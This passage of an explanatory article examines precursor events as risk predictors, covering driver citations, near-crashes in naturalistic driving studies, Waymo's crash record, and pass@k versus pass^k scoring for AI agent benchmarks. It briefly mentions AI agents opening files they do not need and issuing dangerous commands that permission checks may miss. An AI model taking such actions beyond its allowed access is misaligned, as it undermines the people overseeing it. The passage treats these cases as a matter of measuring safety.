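A higher cutoff makes each flag more informative but misses more crashes. In the 1999 study, the 1,000 drivers with the highest predicted risk had 603 crashes in four years, three times the average rate, but these were only about 2% of all crashes. Gebers and Peck suggest choosing the cutoff based on what happens to the people flagged, since a needless warning letter does much less harm than a needless suspension.

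### Police, mileage and the law

A driver gets a citation only if an officer notices the violation and decides to write one. Two people who speed equally often can have different records if police patrol only one of their routes. In the 2000 study, people in ZIP codes with more Black or Hispanic residents received more citations than their other characteristics predicted. They also had more crashes than predicted, so heavier policing may not be the whole explanation. The study could not separate the effects of policing, traffic conditions and driving behavior.

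The tables also do not adjust for mileage. People who drive more have more chances to get a ticket and to crash, so part of the correlation between tickets and crashes reflects distance. From 1996 to 1998, men had almost twice as many citations as women and 1.25 times as many crashes, and Gebers attributes much of this gap to men driving more. An insurer predicting claims hardly needs to know why a customer is likely to crash, but an authority trying to find bad drivers could end up punishing people who drive a lot.

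The law limits which predictors an authority can use. Gebers and Peck warn that California might be unable to defend suspending licenses on the basis of age or sex. Leaving out age and sex reduces accuracy only slightly. In the 1999 study, an equation with past citations, crashes, age, sex and license type identified 27.4% of the drivers who crashed over four years, compared with 26.5% for an equation with only citations and crashes.

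The sample also leaves out drivers killed in crashes, because the researchers removed people whose records showed that they had died.

### Precursor events and rarer harms

A traffic violation is a precursor event, meaning that it shares causes with a rarer, more harmful one. Precursors become more useful as the harm gets rarer, because there are then too few past cases of the harm itself to identify who is at risk.

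If a type of crash were 100 times as rare, but drivers' relative differences in risk and the relationship between risk and citations were the same, a driver's past crashes of that type would correlate about .001 with future ones. Citations would correlate about .013 with those future crashes. Researchers would need more than 7 million drivers for an 80% chance of detecting the first correlation, but only about 50,000 for the second.

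This advantage disappears if the rare harm has different causes from the common events used to predict it. Speeding tickets may be of little use in predicting who will have a seizure at the wheel, however many years of tickets researchers collect. Researchers can find out whether tickets predict such crashes only by comparing the two. A developer who counts an AI agent's minor unsafe acts, such as opening files it has no need to read, to predict serious failures also has to show that the two share causes.

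Even when violations and crashes share causes, a count of violations can be a poor predictor of crashes if some people's violations are more likely to be noticed, or if the response to a violation changes how the person drives afterward. If a developer corrects an agent after each serious error, its past errors may predict as little as California's drunk-driving convictions did. Near-crashes probably share more causes with crashes than most tickets do, and researchers can record them without relying on police.

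## Recorded driving, mileage and near-crashes

In a naturalistic driving study, researchers fit ordinary cars with cameras, GPS and motion sensors that run for months. These instruments can record near-crashes and how people drive without an examiner beside them, and they measure drivers' exposure in miles.

### Risk per year and risk per mile

The British survey of about 18,500 drivers shows how much the choice of exposure measure matters. TRL asked most of them how far they had driven in the past year and how many accidents they had had in the past three years. These are the results for men in three of the survey's six mileage groups.

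| Average miles per year | Accidents per year | Accidents per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1,490 | 0.119 | 80 |
| 7,420 | 0.129 | 17 |
| 42,350 | 0.260 | 6 |

Of two men typical of the first and last rows, the one with higher mileage has 2.2 times as many accidents per year, but the one with lower mileage has 13 times as many per mile. An insurer that charges by the year should therefore charge the high-mileage man more. A parent who needs one of them to drive a child across town, and knows nothing else about them, should choose the high-mileage man.

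After adjusting for age, experience and other factors, TRL found that accidents per year rose in proportion to mileage raised to the power 0.279. Doubling mileage therefore raises accidents per year by about 21% and lowers accidents per mile by 39%. High-mileage men did a third of their driving on motorways, compared with 14% for the lowest-mileage men, but allowing for road type hardly changed the exponent. TRL suggests that frequent drivers may get more practice, or that less competent people may choose to drive less. Poor memory could also flatten the curve by putting people who misjudge their mileage in the wrong group.

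Comparisons between groups can reverse in the same way. Men in their thirties had more accidents per year than women the same age (0.092 against 0.073), but women had more per million miles (13.5 against 7.2). In TRL's model, which compares people who drive the same distance, women over 30 had about 10% fewer accidents than men.

Some miles are also riskier than others. In the model, accidents are 2.6 times as likely in the dark as in daylight, partly because of things that go with night driving, such as alcohol. They are 0.65 times as likely on rural roads as on roads in built-up areas. Someone who drives only in town, half the time in the dark, would have about 2.8 times as many accidents as someone who drives the same distance on rural roads in daylight.

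### New drivers on camera

For *Do elevated gravitational-force events while driving predict crashes and near crashes?* (2012), Simons-Morton, Zhang and colleagues recorded the driving of 42 newly licensed Virginia teenagers for 18 months. They counted hard maneuvers, such as sudden braking and sharp turns, that exceeded a set force. Scientific American's *New Driver Style Predicts Crash Risk* reports that the rate of these maneuvers ranged from almost none to 50 per 100 miles. Together, the teenagers had 37 impacts and 242 near misses.

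The rate of hard maneuvers correlated .60 with the rate of crashes and near-crashes, while citations in California correlated only .096 with later crashes. Much of the gap arises because the teenagers averaged 6.6 crashes and near-crashes each, so chance affected their rates less. But 87% of those events were near-crashes, so the .60 correlation is weak evidence of how well hard maneuvers predict crashes alone. The two measures also overlap, because braking hard to avoid a collision can count as both a hard maneuver and a near-crash. With only 42 drivers, the 95% interval runs from about .36 to .76.

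Simons-Morton and colleagues reduced the overlap by using one month's hard maneuvers to predict whether a driver would have a crash or near-crash the next month. Each unit increase in the rate raised the odds by 7% (interval 2% to 12%). If the unit is one maneuver per 100 miles, ten more per 100 miles would roughly double the odds. The area under the curve, a common measure of accuracy, was 0.76. Given one month with a crash or near-crash and one without, the model would assign the first a higher risk 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This ranking is useful, but the outcome it predicts was common, happening to the average teenager about every three months.

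Simons-Morton and Ehsani (2016), in *Learning to Drive Safely*, report that about a third of the teenagers had few or no crashes and near-crashes throughout. Another third had many and did not improve. The rest started with a high rate, but after about six months it fell quickly to nearly that of the safest group. Even an exam that measured risk perfectly on the first day could not have separated the last two groups, because they differed in whether they improved with experience.

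Video has also shown that an examiner counting mirror checks could rate new drivers above experienced ones. In a study that Simons-Morton and Ehsani describe, Pradhan and colleagues watched video of 42 new drivers and their parents at the same intersections and merges. At first, the teenagers checked their mirrors and signaled more often than their parents, who tended to do so only when needed. But Freidlin, Dave and colleagues (2018) report in *Measuring Risky Driving Behavior Using an mHealth Smartphone App* that young drivers make four to five times as many hard maneuvers as adults. Their sensors also recorded false events from potholes and speed bumps, which they had to filter out.

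### Near-crashes in the 100-Car study

The 100-Car study, described in *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes* (Guo, Klauer and colleagues, 2010), recorded drivers of all ages around Washington, D.C., for about a year. Each car had cameras covering five views, motion sensors, and radar hidden behind plastic license plates. Software flagged moments such as braking at 0.6 g, which slows a car by about 13 miles per hour every second. Reviewers then checked more than 110,000 flagged moments on video.

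They counted any contact that transferred measurable energy as a crash, even a tire strike. A near-crash was an event in which somebody had to brake, steer or accelerate close to the vehicle's limits to avoid one. *Analysis of factors affecting crash under risk scenarios* puts the total distance at 2 million miles, which gives these rates:

| Event | Number | Average distance per event |
|---|---|---|
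| Near-crash | 761 | 2,600 miles |
| Crash of any kind | 69 | 29,000 miles |
| Crash reported to police | 12 | 170,000 miles |
| Crash reported to police, with an injury or air bag | 5 | 400,000 miles |

The count of 69 leaves out 13 crashes with incomplete data. Of the 69, 57 would not have appeared in police records. Five serious crashes are too few to identify what causes such crashes, so researchers want to use near-crashes as well.

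Guo and colleagues found that drivers had 23% more crashes for each additional near-crash (interval roughly 14% to 33%). Their model did not include mileage, and some of the 234 drivers had only borrowed the car occasionally, so part of the 23% may reflect that people who drove more had more of both.

### When a near-crash can stand in for a crash

Guo and colleagues set two conditions. The first, which applies to traffic tickets too, is that near-crashes and crashes share causes. In their example, making a machine safer for workers' hands would not prevent deaths from objects falling off the roof.

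The second condition is a stable ratio, meaning that there are about as many near-crashes per crash in one situation as in another. Guo and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary study of distraction. Drivers were distracted in 10 of 15 crashes, but in only 50 of 150 moments of ordinary driving. The odds ratio compares the two:

(10 × 100) / (5 × 50) = 4

Now add 45 near-crashes, in two different ways.

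| Events counted | Distracted | Not distracted | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes only | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1.35 to 11.79 |
| With 3 near-crashes per crash in both groups | 40 | 20 | 4 | 2.13 to 7.52 |
| With 1.5 per distracted crash and 6 per other crash | 25 | 35 | 1.43 | 0.77 to 2.63 |

With a stable ratio, the near-crashes leave the estimate unchanged and make it more precise. With an unstable one, they almost hide the danger of distraction. In general, if there are *a* near-crashes per crash when a risk factor is present and *b* when it is absent, then

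combined odds ratio = crash odds ratio × (1 + *a*) / (1 + *b*)

The 100-Car data only partly met the first condition. Crashes and near-crashes involved about the same number of contributing factors, such as distraction or bad weather (2.04 and 2.14 on average). But drivers failed to react before 34% of crashes, compared with 5% of near-crashes. Guo and colleagues argue that a driver's reaction determines how a dangerous situation ends but does not cause it. Some causes, however, also stop drivers from reacting. Drivers were drowsy in 20% of crashes but only 13% of near-crashes, probably because drowsy drivers are less likely to brake in time to avoid a crash.

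Counts of near misses by AI agents could mislead in the same way. If a developer counts the dangerous commands that a permission check blocked, the count will leave out any that the check cannot detect.

The data did not meet the second condition. There were 25 near-crashes per crash in conflicts with a vehicle ahead, but two per crash when no other vehicle was involved. Coming up behind a slower vehicle moving at a steady speed led to 155 near-crashes and no crashes. There were 13 near-crashes per crash on dry roads and about 8 on wet ones.

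Guo and colleagues then calculated how much this affected estimates of real risk factors.

| Risk factor | Odds ratio, crashes only | Odds ratio, crashes and near-crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Drowsiness | 7.12 (3.94 to 12.87) | 4.32 (3.48 to 5.36) |
| Complex distraction, such as dialing a phone | 5.58 (2.23 to 13.98) | 4.29 (3.11 to 5.91) |
| Wet, icy or snowy road | 3.11 (1.81 to 5.33) | 1.56 (1.28 to 1.90) |
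| Bad weather | 1.79 (0.89 to 3.63) | 1.12 (0.87 to 1.44) |
| Darkness, dawn or dusk | 1.40 (0.86 to 2.28) | 1.21 (1.04 to 1.40) |

Adding near-crashes lowered all five estimates and narrowed their intervals. Guo and colleagues conclude that the combined figures are conservative, so a factor that looks dangerous is at least as dangerous as those figures indicate.

Their own counts for traffic density contradict this as a general rule. There were 41 crashes and 244 near-crashes in free-flowing traffic, and 7 crashes and 191 near-crashes in denser but stable traffic. By the formula above, including near-crashes would multiply the estimated risk of the denser traffic, relative to free-flowing traffic, by about four. A driver who commutes in such traffic could have many near-crashes but little risk of a crash.

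One solution is to estimate the ratio separately for each situation. *Crashes and crash-surrogate events* does this with a statistical model that predicts the ratio from the circumstances. The model's predictions matched the actual number of crashes reasonably well, but the data included only 13 crashes and 38 near-crashes.

### Are most near-crashes too mild to matter?

Critics object that most near-crashes are minor and may never develop into serious ones. How minor they are depends on how a near-crash is defined. Zhang, Yang and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic road section risk identification model based on connected in-vehicle data*, counted one whenever a car braked harder than about 0.36 g or came within 1.5 seconds of hitting the vehicle ahead. They recorded 1,342 near-crashes in 10,000 kilometers, more than 500 times the rate in the 100-Car study. They rated 57% in the lowest severity class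 and 15% in the highest.

The ratio of near-crashes to crashes also depends on how a study defines a crash. *Crashing Left vs. Right* gives figures from a later American study of 3,545 drivers, which counted a crash whenever a tire left the road. That study recorded 2,272 near-crashes and 1,465 crashes, or fewer than two near-crashes per crash, compared with 11 in the 100-Car study. Researchers therefore need to check that two studies counted the same events before applying the ratio from one to the other.

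*Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies* raises a more technical version of the objection. It applies extreme value statistics, which use the pattern of moderately extreme events to estimate how often more extreme ones should occur. If near-crashes were just milder crashes, the two should fit a single pattern, but the 100-Car data showed a severe discrepancy for near-crashes in which the car almost hit the one ahead. This fits the reaction data. In conflicts with a vehicle ahead, drivers reacted in all 377 near-crashes but in only 5 of 14 crashes. In many of these crashes, then, the driver did not brake at all, rather than braking slightly worse than drivers did in near-crashes.

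The main reply is to count only the more serious near-crashes. *Development of a Naturalistic Observer-Based Rating of Near-Crash Severity* explains that severity is hard to rate because there is no damage or injury to measure and people disagree about how bad a close call was. In *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes*, researchers rated near-crashes by hand and checked whether each severity level looked more like normal driving or like a dangerous event. They concluded that near-crashes of high and moderate severity are useful for studying crash risk.

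This answers only part of the objection, because most of the recorded crashes were mild as well. More than half of the 69 in the 100-Car study were low-force contacts or tire strikes. A severe near-crash may resemble these without being very informative about fatal crashes. TRL provides some evidence on whether injury accidents follow the same patterns as minor ones. It analyzed the 463 injury accidents in its survey separately and found no strong evidence that they varied with mileage, age or experience differently from accidents in general. But the estimates were imprecise, and the survey could not include drivers who had died.

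### A 2026 trial judged by precursor events

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Vehicle Feedback With or Without Parent Communication Training and Teenage Driving Behaviors*, relied on precursor events to judge a safety program. They recruited Ohio drivers aged 16 and 17 whom police had cited for moving violations, and randomly assigned them to three groups. All the teenagers had a recording device in the car for six months. In the first group, the device only recorded. In the second, it also sounded an alert after hard braking, sudden acceleration or driving above 75 miles per hour, and the teenagers received a report every two weeks. The third group received the same feedback, and their parents also saw the reports and learned how to discuss them.

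The analysis covered 240 teenagers, 80 in each group, and 160,095 trips. Risky events included hard braking, sudden acceleration and speeding.

| | No feedback | Feedback only | Feedback and parent training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky events per 1,000 miles | 101.3 | 106.3 | 77.7 |
| Adjusted rate, relative to no feedback (97.5% interval) | – | 0.98 (0.74 to 1.31) | 0.68 (0.51 to 0.90) |
| Adjusted share of miles spent speeding, relative to no feedback (97.5% interval) | – | 0.64 (0.54 to 0.79) | 0.54 (0.47 to 0.68) |

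Parent training with feedback reduced both speeding and risky events. Feedback alone reduced the share of miles spent speeding by 36% but left the rate of risky events unchanged. The trial cannot establish which measure is more closely tied to crashes, so it is unclear whether feedback alone makes teenagers safer.

The size of the difference here also depends on whether risky events are counted per mile or per teenager. The parent-training group drove about 13% farther than the group without feedback, judging by the number and average length of their trips. Before adjustment, the parent-training group had 23% fewer risky events per mile but only about 13% fewer per teenager. The extra driving may be due to chance, but a parent would care about the total number of risky events.

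Yang and colleagues did not report crashes. At the rate for new Ohio drivers in the earlier road-test study, 80 teenagers would have about six police-reported crashes in six months. The trial would have needed about 1,800 teenagers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 32% reduction in crashes. It had roughly 100,000 risky events to analyze.

As with training for a road test, teenagers could improve on the researchers' measure without having fewer crashes. The alerts used the same braking and acceleration thresholds as the researchers' count, so a teenager could learn to stay just under them. But alerts alone did not reduce the count, so the improvement in the parent-training group probably involved more than avoiding alerts. Crashes should also fall if parents persuaded their children to leave more room and slow down earlier. If the teenagers mainly learned to brake more gently,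 crashes in which the driver never brakes would be as common as before.

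## Self-driving cars and the miles needed to show safety

In May 2012, a self-driving Toyota Prius built by Google passed a road test in Las Vegas, the first any American state had given a self-driving car. According to official records described in Harris's *How Google's Autonomous Car Passed the First U.S. State Self-Driving Test*, Google chose the route and set limits on the weather and types of road. Over 14 miles, the car stopped for pedestrians, merged onto a freeway and backed off when a bicycle weaved in front of it. But it halted at some roadworks, and Google's engineers had to take control twice. The course had no roundabouts. Nevada's head of motor vehicles told colleagues that they couldn't fail the car for something Google said it could not yet do.

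The license that followed allowed only further testing. An average American driver has a reported crash about once every 500,000 miles, so almost anyone could drive 14 miles without one. As Gavran argued, examiners testing a human learner can rely on what they know about people in general, but in 2012 nobody had comparable knowledge of self-driving cars. Researchers and regulators therefore looked at records of real driving, and companies added simulations and staged emergencies.

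### How far is far enough?

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how many miles such a record would need. Their 2016 report for RAND, a research organization, starts from the American death rate in 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Their first calculation is the rule of three with miles in place of runs. To be confident at level *C* that the probability of a death in any one mile is no higher than *F*, the number of miles a car must drive without a death is

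*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *F*)

With *C* = 0.95 and *F* = 0.0000000109, *n* is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Even a fleet with a fifth of the human death rate would have a 45% chance of a death along the way, and would have to drive further if one occurred.

Proving that a car is better than human drivers usually takes much longer. Let *H* be the human death rate and *A* the improvement, such as 0.2 for 20%. Over *n* miles, we expect the car to have *nAH* fewer deaths than human drivers would. Its own count will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(*n*(1 − *A*)*H*). For 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, the gap has to be 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487 times that standard deviation. Solving for *n* gives

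*n* = 2.487² × (1 − *A*) / (*A*²*H*)

Showing a 20% improvement would take about 11 billion miles. Because *A* is squared, smaller improvements take far more miles to show, and a 5% improvement would take 215 billion.

| What the miles have to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
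| The car's rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the human one, if the car is 20% better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety before release by test-driving alone. They considered their estimates optimistic because they had assumed that human drivers' rates of deaths, injuries and crashes were fixed and exactly known. The death rate had fallen from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles in two decades, mostly through better vehicle design, and many injuries and crashes go unreported.

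Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle*, replied that crashes might be the important measure, and that showing safety on that measure would take only about a million miles. Seat belts and airbags would still prevent most crashes from killing anyone. This argument works if a self-driving car's crashes are no deadlier than a human's, which is the same stable-ratio condition that near-crashes have to meet. The million-mile figure also assumes no crashes, and Google's cars had already had 11 in 1.3 million miles, though most were too minor to report to the state.

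### Waymo's record

Google's project became Waymo, which now runs a taxi service with no one at the wheel. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles this way, nearly the distance in RAND's first calculation, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes its crash rates alongside those of human drivers in the same places.

| Most serious outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo crashes, actual and expected at the human rate | Reduction (95% interval) |
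|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 and 1,024 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 and 437 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 and 58 | 95% (85% to 99%) |

The counts in the fourth column follow from Waymo's percentages and its estimates of crashes avoided. The intervals are exact Poisson intervals based on those counts, with the human crash rate treated as known. They account for chance variation in the number of Waymo crashes, but not for errors in matching the Waymo data to the human data.

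Waymo calculates the human crash rates from police crash reports and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where it has driven too little to compare. Crash rates differ within a county, so Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Crash rates are also generally higher late at night, but the comparison can't adjust for this because the mileage data don't include the time of day.

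Federal rules have required Waymo to report even very minor crashes, while human drivers leave many crashes unreported. To account for this, Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes, assuming that 32% of them are never reported to police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not adjust the human rates for the other two outcomes, which probably makes its results look slightly worse than they are.

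The human benchmark should also count crashed vehicles per mile rather than crashes per mile, because Waymo's miles come only from its own cars. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. Dividing human crashes by human miles would therefore make Waymo look almost twice as bad by comparison.

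On surface streets in these cities, Waymo's cars clearly have injury and airbag crashes less often than human drivers. Serious crashes are also clearly less frequent overall, although that estimate rests on only three crashes. If there had been nine, the reduction would still be 84%. Results for single cities can be much less certain. Waymo (2026) reports no serious crashes in its first 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about 1.2. A fleet no safer than those drivers would have a 30% chance of having none over the same distance.

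The data are still too limited to show whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over 271.3 million miles. Waymo does not publish deaths as a separate category because it has too few miles for a meaningful comparison. If its true death rate were 80% below the national rate, Waymo would need roughly 580 million miles for an 80% chance of showing any improvement. It would reach that total around the end of 2027 at its current pace of about 4 million miles a week. If its death rate were only 20% lower, it would need more than 50 years at that pace.

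Koopman made this objection in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, when Waymo was giving about 50,000 rides a week. He called it premature to claim that the company was already saving lives, and estimated that matching an average American driver would take perhaps 20 years without a death. The fleet has since grown so much that the wait is now far shorter, but the distinction between injuries and deaths still holds.

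### Independent checks and criticism

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers read reports of 736 crashes from several companies between 2021 and 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. The 22% that qualified included 64 crashes involving driverless Waymos over about 50 million miles, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had. Allowing for chance, the reduction is between about 59% and 75%. The researchers may also have misjudged some reports, but to erase the difference, they would need to have wrongly excluded about 136 driverless Waymo crashes, more than twice as many as they kept.

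The result varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where it had driven little. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistency in which crashes count as reportable. Waymo, using data from more years, reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes there.

A car that brakes abruptly could rarely hit anyone but often be hit from behind. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the paper behind the IIHS announcement, found that Waymos rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did and were rear-ended 40% less often. So Waymo's caution does not seem to harm other drivers, though the reduction was smaller for rear-end crashes than for most other types.

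Another objection is that empty cars have nobody inside to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to classify federal crash reports and found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among the more severe crashes, someone was injured in 28% of those with driverless cars and 66% of those with human drivers. The share was 44% for occupied driverless cars, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes are down by as much as injury crashes. As a rough estimate, if every Waymo had carried passengers and injury crashes had risen in proportion to Jang's figures (from 28% to 44%), Waymo would have had about 285 injury crashes instead of 183, still 72% fewer than human drivers.

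Streetsblog USA also argues that the average human driver is far too low a standard, because that average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo says the average is the right comparison for measuring what its cars change on the roads, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. The nearest alternative is a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re of insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo's cars had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have newer safety features. This only partly answers the objection, because people driving newer cars are not always alert.

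A 2026 report by Impact NYC claimed that Waymo has fewer injury crashes than New York's taxis and other for-hire cars but more crashes with a serious injury or death. Miller (2026) rejects the claim. Waymo's own count includes only three crashes with a serious injury or death, so any comparison is very sensitive to how each side defines a serious injury. Waymo also says there are no reliable public data on crash rates and mileage for human taxi drivers.

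Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeway crashes and any crash in which nothing touches its car. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes one such crash, in which an SUV tried to pass a Waymo on a freeway and hit a pickup truck, which then crashed through a railing and fell onto the road below. Police data also omit untouched vehicles, so excluding them treats robotaxis and human drivers alike, but it could hide harm if robotaxis behave in ways that lead others to crash.

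Zipper (2026) concludes in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* that we don't know. That is right for self-driving cars in general. IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because other companies do not publish their driverless mileage. No federal rule requires them to, and a company with a poor record has little reason to do so voluntarily.

### Takeovers and staged emergencies

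While self-driving cars still had test drivers, companies in California had to report each year how often automated driving ended and a human took over. A takeover shows that a person or the software ended automated driving, but not whether the car would have crashed. This limits the value of takeovers as a precursor event, even though they are much more frequent than crashes.

Suppose one company's drivers take over from the car ten times in 10,000 miles, and one of those takeovers prevents a crash. Another company's drivers take over only twice in the same distance, but both takeovers prevent a crash. The second company's car is more dangerous, even though its drivers take over less often.

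The count also depends on where a company tests and what it tells its drivers. At the time of the Nevada test, Google's policy was for humans to take over at railroad crossings without signals. A company that avoided such crossings would record fewer takeovers with the same software. Telling drivers to wait longer before intervening would also lower the count, but it would make the tests more dangerous. Developers can replay each takeover in simulation to estimate what would have happened without it. This makes the count more informative, but the count then depends on their simulator.

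Staged tests put the car into situations that it might not meet in millions of ordinary miles. Waymo (2023) cites collision-avoidance tests and reconstructions of fatal crashes as part of its case for safety. In the reconstructions, engineers simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with Waymo's software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. In the collision-avoidance tests, Waymo compares the software with a model of a sober driver who is already looking at the danger, which is a higher standard than the average human driver.

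Such tests measure the share of dangerous situations that end in a crash, as hazard perception tests are meant to do for people. They do not measure how often the car gets into those situations. Because the scenarios come from human crashes, they may miss mistakes that only software would make.

### Two ways to need fewer miles

RAND's calculation assumes we know nothing about a car except its mileage and the number of deaths it has caused. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, calls this unrealistic because nobody would put a car on the road without good evidence that it was safe. It describes a Bayesian alternative that calculates how much driving without accidents adds to the confidence engineers already had.

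A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose that a car's death rate is either a tenth of the human rate or just above the human rate, and that engineers give the first possibility a probability *q*. After *n* miles without a death, the odds that the car is the dangerous kind are

(1 − *q*)/*q* × e^(−0.9*nH*)

where *H* is again the human death rate. The 0.9 is the difference between the two possible rates, as a fraction of *H*. For 95% confidence that the car is the safer kind, these odds must fall to 1 to 19.

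| Initial confidence in the safer rate | Miles without a death for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50% | 300 million |
| 80% | 159 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 95% | none |

Engineers who start with 90% confidence need about a quarter of RAND's distance, while those who start with 50% need slightly more than RAND's. As with the new contrast dye, most of the reduction comes from the starting assumption, which here must be based on evidence such as design reviews and staged tests. The result is also sensitive to a single death. If the first death came at 76 million miles, the confidence of engineers who had started at 90% would drop to about 66%.

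The second method reduces the number of simulated drives rather than real miles, by concentrating them where failures are likely. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, describes three steps. A statistical model first learns where the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions seems to lie, choosing each new test near that boundary. Engineers then draw some tests from the likely failure region and the rest from ordinary operation. Finally, they weight each result by how much more or less likely its conditions would have been in ordinary use:

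estimated failure rate = (1/*n*) × sum of *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) over the failures

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability of conditions *x* in ordinary operation, and *q*(*x*) is their probability in the tests.

For example, suppose a car ahead stops suddenly in fog on 1 trip in 10,000, and the software crashes in 1% of those cases. The overall rate is one crash in a million trips, so ordinary simulation would need about 3 million trips to produce three crashes. If engineers instead run 20,000 simulated trips and put the stopped car into half of them, they should see about 100 crashes. Each crash gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimated rate is 100 × 0.0002 / 20,000, the same one in a million.

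This estimate is accurate only if the simulator and the assumed frequency of the danger are. If cars actually stop dead in fog on 1 trip in 1,000, the true crash rate is ten times the estimate. The estimate also leaves out any failure region that the first step didn't find. In the example, 10,000 trips still come from ordinary driving, but even if none of them ends in a crash, the rule of three limits the rate of other crashes only to about 3 in 10,000, which is 300 times the rate the engineers estimated. DNV reports tighter bounds than ordinary simulation gave for an automatic cruise control and a drone, but says that any guarantee depends on the simulator and the assumed operating conditions being realistic.

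### When the software changes

All these records may describe versions of the car that have since been replaced. Waymo's comparison pools the miles driven by every version of its software and hardware since it began driverless service. The company says that recent miles make up most of the total, and that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for reliable comparisons. It also says it uses a separate review, with simulation and other tests, to decide whether each new version is safe to release. The pooled record fairly describes the fleet's driving so far, but the newest version could be worse than the average.

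How long a new software version takes to show that it is as safe as human drivers depends on the severity of the outcome measured. Suppose Waymo updated the software on all its cars and they kept driving 4 million miles a week. If no serious crash occurred, it would take between three and four weeks to show that the new version causes no more serious crashes than human drivers do. For deaths, it would take about 16 months. If Waymo updates its software more often than that, no version will drive far enough to show from its own record that it causes no more deaths than human drivers do.

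An update that doubles the rate of some kind of crash is a more realistic worry than a return to the human level, which would be a very large decline for Waymo. If injury crashes doubled, Waymo would have an 80% chance of detecting the change after about 13 million miles, or three weeks, and eight or nine extra injury crashes would have happened by then. Serious crashes are about 60 times as rare in its fleet, so the same test for them would take more than three and a half years.

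Injury crashes can therefore give early warning of a faulty update if the fault also causes more of them. An update that made the software slightly worse at changing lanes would probably raise the injury count quickly. One that made it fail to recognize a rare type of emergency vehicle might not change the count at all before the first serious crash. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* mentions later work that carries some confidence over from an old version to a new one. This requires evidence about how much the update could have changed the car's behavior, which the old version's miles cannot provide.

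## Pass rates of AI agents and what they leave out

Waymo can count crashes over millions of miles of real driving. An AI agent has no such record before release, so its developer relies largely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a grader that scores each attempt.

τ-bench, from the software company Sierra, is a widely used example. Its airline version has 50 tasks. In each one, a language model plays a customer who wants something, such as a different flight. The agent talks to the customer, looks up and edits bookings in a simulated database, and has to follow a written airline policy. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the state it should be in, and the agent generally passes if the two match. Evaluators run every task, often several times, and report the share of runs that passed.

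An agent's score depends on the model, the scaffold (the software that gives the model tools and returns the results), and how much text the agent is allowed to process. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which better scaffolds raised scores on a software engineering benchmark by as much as 20%. It also cites an evaluation in which agents kept getting better at hacking tasks as the evaluators let them process more text, up to 50 million tokens (short pieces of words).

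### One success in several tries, or success every time

Evaluators who run each task several times can report two quite different figures. Pass@*k* is the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in *k* tries, and pass^*k* is the chance that it succeeds in all *k*. Suppose an agent has run a task *n* times and passed *c* times. If we draw *k* of those runs at random, then

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

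pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, which is zero if *b* is larger than *a*. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks. If an agent passes 8 of 10 runs of a task, its pass^5 on that task is 56/252, or 22%. Its pass@5 is 100%, because only two runs failed, so any five include a success.

Pass@*k* suits a programmer who can try five patches and keep the one that works, or a tester who wants to know whether an agent can carry out an attack at all. Pass^*k* suits an airline that needs the agent to treat every customer correctly.

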